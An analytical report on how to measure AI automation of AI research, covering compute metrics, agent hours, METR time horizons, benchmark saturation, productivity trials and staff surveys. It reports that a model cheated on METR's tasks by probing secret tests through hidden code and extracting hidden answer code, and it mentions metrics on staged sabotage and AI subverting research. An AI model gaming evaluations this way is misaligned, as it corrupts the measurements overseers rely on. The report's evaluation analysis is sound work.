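**Capital share** is the cost of research compute divided by all research spending. It should rise as companies replace researchers with AI, but it also rises when they train bigger models. Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers and $300 million on compute, a capital share of 75%. If it replaces half its researchers with AI agents that cost the same to run, the share rises to 87.5%. If it instead keeps all its researchers and triples its compute for larger training runs, the share rises even more, to 90%, without any automation. Companies could easily calculate their capital share from their accounts, but there is no public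 series for it.

**The distribution of compute** helps to separate these cases. If a company uses a growing share of its compute to run models for its own staff, especially compared with what it uses for customers, it is probably using those models for more of its work. But the share can fall as automation increases if the models become cheaper to run. Growth figures alone reveal little about the size of the share. OpenAI reported that internal coding models' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could now be anywhere from a trivial amount to most of the total.

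Anthropic's figures put a rough upper limit on how much research compute AI directs. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute used for the AI-driven part of it. The 12% doesn't measure how much of the research AI drives. But if the total includes the AI-driven compute, the AI-driven part can't have been more than about half, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. The true share could be much lower.

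**Researcher time allocation** would be measured by software that classifies what researchers do on their screens. A shift from writing code or analysing results to directing AI and reviewing its work would be strong evidence of automation, but it wouldn't show that researchers were getting more done. The software would also miss any thinking they did away from the computer.

There are no public data of this kind, but an internal study that Anthropic published in October 2026 comes closest. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Reading everything they produced could have taken some teams more than half the working week, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила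 джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). These findings suggest that human attention is a bottleneck, but the session percentages don't measure how researchers divide their time.

**Researcher headcount** is the only metric in this group for which a fall would suggest automation. A rise wouldn't rule out automation, because people can become more valuable while AI still depends on them for some tasks. Anthropic's technical teams kept growing while junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. AI may have caused some of the shift away from junior hires, but the company was also growing quickly and reorganising its teams. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how unequal researchers' performance is. A wider gap could mean some people get far more out of AI than others, although research performance is hard to measure.

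**AI use in high-stakes decisions** would be measured by surveying staff whenever the company launches a major training run, divides compute between teams or releases a model. The surveys would record whether AI supplied the analysis, generated the options or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A rise would show that AI was influencing the direction of research, but not that its advice was good, and staff might understate its role to protect their reputations. This is probably the metric most likely to show the last human bottleneck disappearing. Because it reveals company strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting it to governments in confidence.

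**Permission lists** record which actions AI may take without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. A longer list would show that a company had formally given AI more authority, but not how often AI used it. A short list can overstate human oversight if people approve every request without reading it.

The other eight metrics cover what AI can do, how fast software improves, and whether people can still oversee the work.

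| Metric | What a rise would suggest | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | AI could do more of the work | That companies have handed the work over |
| Performance of AI alone against people working with AI | People add less on the tested tasks | That they add less on long, ambiguous projects |
| Share of staged sabotage that overseers catch | Oversight tools have improved | Whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
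| Misaligned behaviour in tests | AI needs closer oversight | How it behaves in real research |
| Gains in compute efficiency | Software is improving | That AI caused the improvement |
| Staff reports of AI use and its benefits | Staff find AI more useful | How much more they produce |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Oversight is falling short | Whether AI made more errors or reviewers found more |
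| Incidents of AI subverting real research | AI needs closer oversight | The true number, since some may go undetected |

Many of the fourteen are lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened. Test scores can give earlier warning, but it is hard to predict from them when companies will hand research work over to AI.

### Experiments and agent time

No leading company regularly publishes the share of its experiments that AI designs or runs, so the public evidence consists of individual projects. In the clearest one, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents closed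 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This work shows that AI can design all the experiments when a project has a clear way to score results, but it doesn't show how common such projects are.

If companies did publish the share of experiments that AI designs, the figure would depend heavily on how they counted. Suppose agents design 990 small experiments, people design 10 large ones, and each large one uses a thousand times as much compute as a small one. AI then designed 99% of the experiments by number, but only 9% by compute. A regulator would want both figures. A useful series would also give separate figures for choosing a question, designing the test, running it and interpreting the result,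 because AI may take over these steps at very different times.

Companies have begun to report how long their agents work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) accompanied the company's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI set this goal, defined it and judged that it had met it, as Gear Live (2026) points out. Its agents did about 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this more than three days of "research output", while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents. Agents therefore account for 76% of all workdays, but they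 would be doing three-quarters of the research only if a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of a researcher's.

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. That figure covers time spent computing and using tools, whether or not the work was useful. Such ratios depend on whether a company counts the time agents spend waiting. If agents wait for 80% of a session, counting whole sessions gives five times as many hours as counting only active time. The ratios also have no upper limit, so they can keep rising long after extra agents have stopped contributing much.

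| Measure | Latest value | Source | Saturation point | Main way of misreading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code at Google | 75% of new code | Google | 100% | Treating all company code as AI research |
| AI-written code at Anthropic | Over 80% of merged lines, May 2026 | Anthropic | 100% | Reading the broader 90% estimate as later growth |
| Research work that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | Raj | 100% | Taking "leads" to mean that Claude sets the direction |
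| Research moments where the model chose a better next step | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic | 100% at most | Forgetting that the researcher had gone off course in every case |
| Agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | 3.1, published September 2026 | Gear Live | None | Counting agent days as researchers replaced |
| Agent hours per human hour at Anthropic | 6 for employee-directed agents, August 2026 | Business Today | None | Treating running time as useful work |
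| Sessions spent directing and supervising AI | 22%, spring 2026 | Business Today | 100% | Treating a share of sessions as a share of working time |
| Research compute that AI directs at Anthropic | At most about half, July 2026 | Calculated from Raj | 100% | Confusing it with the 12% that went to safety |
| Share of experiments AI designs or runs | No public series | None | 100% | Counting small and large experiments equally |
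| Capital share of research spending | No public series | None | 100% | Mistaking larger training runs for automation |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | No public series | None | AI involved in every decision | Assuming that AI's advice was good |

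## Testing how well AI does research engineering

Tests may give regulators earlier warning than records of use do, because a model may be able to do research work before a company gives it that work. Most tests cover research engineering, because a computer can check the results. Models have improved at engineering so quickly that some of these tests no longer measure much. Tests of research judgement are newer and far smaller, and models still do badly on them.

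### One task from start to score

METR's RE-Bench contains seven research-engineering problems. AI agents and human experts work on them under time limits, and a program scores their solutions. Anthropic runs a similar task each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The score is how many times faster the final version runs, so cutting a 52-minute training run to one minute would score 52.

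Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speed-up on this test doesn't mean that the company can train its products 52 times faster. A threefold speed-up already removes two-thirds of the original running time, and going from 3 to 52 only shortens the remaining third. Comparing models is more useful than looking at the multiple itself, provided that Anthropic keeps the starting code and the checks the same.

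### Benchmarks that run out of room

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data and has to rerun the code and get the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning their scores were close to the highest possible. That maximum is often below 100% because some of a benchmark's questions contain errors. CORE-Bench measured progress clearly during those fifteen months, but it can't measure further improvement.

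PaperBench, from OpenAI, is harder because the agent has to write the code for a published paper itself. A detailed rubric determines the score. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. It scores agents by each competition's own measure and compares them with the human leaderboard. Early scores on both benchmarks are out of date. CORE-Bench scores went from 20% to saturation in fifteen months, so low scores from a year or two ago aren't evidence of what current models can't do.

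These benchmarks also use published material, so a model may have seen the answers during training or may find them online. Scores can also be too low if the testers' set-up holds a model back. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from PostTrainBench, which gives agents a fixed time to improve small language models. GPT-5.5 kept stopping before its time was up, and someone had to prompt it to continue. Without those prompts, its score would have reflected its habit of stopping early as well as its skill.

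### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's time horizon is a measure of AI ability that has meaning outside any one benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR's summary of the paper, the time people take is a useful measure of difficulty because it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

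Most of the human times come from professionals whom METR pays to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. An agent then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

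Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h and 80% when t equals h divided by 4^(1/k).

GPT-5 shows how far apart the two horizons can be. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that at its release in August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those values imply a k of about 0.8, a shallow curve. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 27% of eight-hour tasks but reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it accurately.

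The curve is shallow because length is only one of the things that make a task hard. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so either can show how fast models are improving. But a threshold stated in hours has to include a success rate, because GPT-5 would have passed a one-hour threshold at 50% and missed it at 80%.

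A threshold based on time horizons also has to specify the set of tasks. When METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026), but they still changed somewhat, and a small change can be enough to move a model across the threshold.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In May 2026 METR warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

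To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, there are few failures to fit a curve to, and the 50% point may lie beyond the longest tasks. In that case the estimate is an extrapolation, and results on a few long tasks can change it a lot. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is good evidence that a model has passed a 12-hour threshold, but it doesn't show whether the model has passed a 40-hour one.

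METR responded with a new suite of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the trend METR had already measured.

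More than six months passed between the warning and the new results. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown about three and a half times in that period. Even with a suitable suite, METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some models. A regulator who relies on this measure has to count those delays as part of the lead time.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

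METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon using three ways of scoring such attempts. The last column applies a hypothetical 40-hour threshold.

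| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Past 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

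METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. A regulator whose rule mentioned only hours would have had no basis for that judgement.

METR's standard rule can also create a false signal later. If the next model has the same skills but cheats less, more of its attempts count as successes and its horizon rises, so the developer seems to have made faster progress than it did. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats. A regulator should therefore decide before the test how to count cheating, and ask for the cheating rate as well as the horizon. It must also choose between the central estimate and one end of the interval. Under the standard rule,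 the top of Sol's interval reaches 40 hours, although the central estimate is far lower.

### Tests on companies' own research tasks

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most research. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions that a newcomer could follow and results that a program can check. Companies can also measure how well AI does the work their researchers give it.

OpenAI did this when it announced its "automated research intern" in September 2026. It defined the intern as a system that carries out research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier reviewed records of researchers' tasks, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded where the outcome could be established. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more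 than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, which didn't require the intern to work unaided, but a regulator would have been wrong to conclude from the milestone that AI could do several days of research alone.

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

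OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may reflect a change in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and coding tasks of the kind above, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they shifted to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be about 66%, even if the agents had not improved. A change in tasks can also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. A company could remove most of this bias by also reporting the success rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

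Even so, AI seems to do much worse on real work than on METR's suite. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert capability scores into METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as high. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

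However, the two sets of hours measure slightly different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might be up to ten times faster. That could explain most of the gap, but it would leave a factor of three or four, which probably comes from work that is messier and harder to check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks for particular outcomes.

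Claude's results look better in Anthropic's records. By May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of the company's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. "Open-ended" here means the engineer didn't know in advance what the answer looked like, as when something keeps crashing for no obvious reason. Once the agent finds the cause, everyone can see that the crashing has stopped, but research questions often lack such a clear end.

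### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested what Claude would do next in a research session, and the best model's score rose from 51% to 64%. The test covers single decisions, and Anthropic argues that it is relevant because daily research is largely a chain of them.

A model isn't necessarily a better researcher if it wins 64% of the comparisons where the researcher had gone off course but only about 20% of those where the researcher had chosen well. If these were the only two kinds of decision, more than two-thirds would have to be wrong turns for the model to win most comparisons overall. The test also leaves out the many ordinary decisions in real sessions that belong in neither group.

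It also leaves out what happens after the decision, when a researcher has to notice over days or weeks that a line of work is failing and decide whether to repair it or start again. A model could be good at each next step and still pursue the wrong project.

### Giving an agent a whole research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested that longer process with what they call a shadow evaluation. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The researchers gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors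 then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

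The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the original authors' ideas. The agents went wrong when early results were disappointing. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, based on weak experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for wasn't possible, although it had 110 hours left. One of the human reviewers called that conclusion "a huge leap".

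AI reviewers, which were separate agents and outside tools, warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts found. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways. It found a better dataset but used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas. The researchers released their logs and reviews so that others can check their explanation of what went wrong.

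The best evidence about models released since then comes from METR's November update, which included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to use, and the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. These tasks are quite different from writing a conference paper, so signs of the same weakness in both are significant.

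### What separates engineering from judgement

In the training-code task, Anthropic supplies the goal, the measure of success and the checks. Claude can try a change, see within minutes whether the code got faster, and keep the change if it did. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no metric that reliably improved when they made a good decision. They had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, whether an experiment was good enough to rule out an idea, and when to abandon a line of work.

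Salvaggio's objection about training on tasks that a program can check is based on the same difference. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

AI reviewers might change this. If they could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. The shadow evaluations don't show whether they can, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by mixing strong unpublished papers with weak ones and checking whether the AI reviewers separate them.

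People disagree about how much AI's lack of judgement slows its development. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big new ideas are rare. On that view, AI that only executes well can still speed up research considerably, because each researcher can direct far more work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If very little does, a regulator who waits for AI to pass tests of judgement will miss a large acceleration.

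AI may already be starting to contribute research ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind recent models had come from. Those working on pretraining, the main stage of training, credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Infobae reports. One said his idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first released model that OpenAI rated as reaching "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

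### Which results can still give early warning

CORE-Bench can provide little further warning. Scores on the training-code task can still rise, but models passed the human mark so long ago that going from 52 to 100 would mean little for the pace of research. METR's old suite has also reached its limit. The new one should be useful for now, but not for long if the 3.6-month doubling time is right. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a suite meant to last a year needs tasks ten times as long as the current horizon, or about ten working weeks. Timing people on enough tasks of that length would be slow and expensive.

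OpenAI's success rates on its own tasks are among the better current indicators, because the tasks come from real research and the rates are far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall. A higher success rate on tasks that take four to eight hours, with the mix of tasks held constant, would suggest that researchers could soon delegate much more.

Shadow evaluations could give the earliest warning of AI taking over research direction, but two papers are too few. If agents improved enough to have a 30% chance of acceptance per paper, both papers would still be rejected about half the time. With ten papers, all would be rejected only about 3% of the time. Unlike pass/fail results, the original authors' scores out of six would also show improvement before the first acceptance.

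The 20% is the result to watch in Anthropic's next-step test, because a rise would mean that models were starting to improve on decisions that researchers had got right. The 64% can keep rising as models get better at avoiding mistakes that researchers made.

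## Judging claims of higher researcher productivity

Tests measure what AI systems can do, but not how much more researchers get done because of them. That is harder to measure because the same person can't do a task for the first time twice, once with AI and once without. Randomized trials come closest to that comparison. Counts of output, such as merged code, are weaker evidence, and people's estimates of their own productivity are weaker still. But the clearest trial used tools from early 2025, and much of the evidence about the newest models comes from staff estimates.

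### A trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. They worked on large open-source projects on which they had an average of five years' experience, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each job took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

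The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they were allowed to use AI, they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time, by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

METR defined the tasks before random assignment, which earlier field experiments had not done. Those experiments counted lines of code or completed changes and found gains of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise such counts by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces, even if the developer achieves no more.

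Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help. METR also tried an AI agent on a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

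The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured matters more for judging current claims than the slowdown itself, which is now out of date. The developers thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly says that the estimate for the original group was essentially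 unchanged. It went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second.

METR doesn't trust the new numbers much either. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers also worked on other things while their agents ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

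Holding back tasks like these can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has work that would take 30 hours without AI, and AI would speed up 10 hours of it tenfold. If the developer keeps those 10 hours of work out of the trial, and AI cuts the time for the rest by 18%, the trial will show that AI makes the developer 1.2 times as fast. Across all the work, AI would make the developer 1.7 times as fast.

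METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was a little more confident that recent models bring "material acceleration", but called the trial method unreliable. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials with fixed tasks. METR's *Notes* describe how it also used 5,305 records of its staff's Claude Code sessions to look for an upper limit on the gains.

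### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code per person at Anthropic rose eightfold between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that this rise implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone.

He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning and writing. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, so code gets a weight of one-half, and AI helps with nothing else. That gives:

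uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift depends surprisingly little on how well code can substitute for other work. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times the code only if coding has become much faster. In one version of the model, coding falls from 50% of their time to 17% but goes 23 times faster, and the uplift is 2.7. If code is a good substitute for other work, they might spend 83% of their time coding and do it 4.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.9.

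The answer depends much more on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The simplest version gives an uplift of 2.0 if that share was a third, and 1.7 if it was a quarter. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits research.

The assumption about the value of a line is the easiest of these to attack. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa's rough central figure of 1.8 reduces the uplift to about 2.1. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper on that trial, thinks a lot of the new code may also have very little value. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, eight times as much code amounts to 2.7 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of 1.6.

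Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. He adds that his model leaves out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding. His central estimate is about 2.5, although others at METR disagree.

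I find the argument persuasive evidence that something large has changed at Anthropic, but weaker evidence for an uplift above 2. The eightfold figure includes people who write product code, whose gains may be very different from those of researchers.

Extra code can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers showing that individual productivity gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) grew several times faster than those gains. A count of merged code does not measure these increases.

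### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked its staff about productivity several times, and their answers have risen quickly.

| Model | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Percentage gain in productivity from using the model | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 people in a Slack poll | "Productivity uplift" | About 4 times |
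| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Staff using the model, number not public | Productivity gain | About 6 times |
| Unreleased model, October 2026 | Staff using the model, number not public | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 12 times |

The last two rows come from The Indian Express, which reports 12 as an average, double the figure for Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes 12 as the upper end of staff estimates.

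The 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 gave estimates ranging from 1.3 to 8 times, a spread that an average would hide. The choice of respondents also matters. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted a thread about an Anthropic survey of "power users" with a median of 2 and a mean above 3. The thread's author suspected that these figures were inflated. People who use AI heavily probably gain more from it than their colleagues do, so their answers can't represent the whole company.

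METR examined the 16-person survey closely because Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used it to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, even within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". A person who thought replacement almost impossible and one who thought it 49% likely would have given the same answer.

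Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, which could have pressured them to lower their estimates, although METR had no reason to think it had. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that as a no. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

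Those flaws would tend to make the model look less capable, but people tend to overestimate gains in their own productivity. A regulator therefore can't correct a staff survey by lowering every answer.

METR considered the later Slack polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't speed up the company by the same amount. Its November report still describes surveys and interviews as "consistent with" AI doubling the pace of progress, in a passage that thezvi quotes. A wide range of answers would have been consistent with a doubling, so this is weak support for it.

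Anthropic's own interpretation of the surveys hasn't held up well. When staff reported that AI made them 4 times as productive, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large, which suggests a figure of around 40. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress roughly doubled, when the surveyed figure was 12. Causes other than AI may explain part of the difference. Otherwise, either the surveys don't measure the kind of uplift Anthropic had in mind, or its estimate of what a doubling requires was much too high.

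The rise from 4 to 12 is some evidence that newer models help more, but it isn't good evidence that they help three times as much, because the respondents and the wording may have changed between polls. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", ETV Bharat reports.

### Time saved, output and the company's pace

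People disagree partly because they use "productivity" to mean three different things: the time a person saves on a task, the value of what that person produces, and how fast the company makes progress.

Saving time doesn't raise output by the same amount, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but that the project hardly needed. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 20 hours. The researcher spends the other 20 hours on extras that would have taken 200 hours by hand but are only as valuable as 40 hours of normal work. Doing everything without AI would have taken 240 hours, so the researcher could honestly report being six times as fast, even though the value of the week's work only doubled.

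METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about both their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff may be thinking about speed on the tasks they do now, which would inflate their answers.

Estimates of value can be too high as well. Seven people in METR's survey gave a figure of 10 or more on at least two of its questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than greater value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. Its own staff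 reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and METR had little way to check most answers against what people produced. Respondents also estimated a median gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial had different participants, so this doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it is another reason to be careful with estimates of past gains.

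Individuals may produce much more while the company speeds up only a little. If every change needs a review, and engineers write code ten times as fast while reviewers work only 1.5 times as fast, the company can't merge changes more than 1.5 times as fast. It can move people into reviewing or automate some of the reviewing, but this takes time. Averaging the gains of engineers and reviewers would not show how much the company had sped up. The effect of extra labour on progress also depends on compute.

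### From 4 times on some tasks to a whole job

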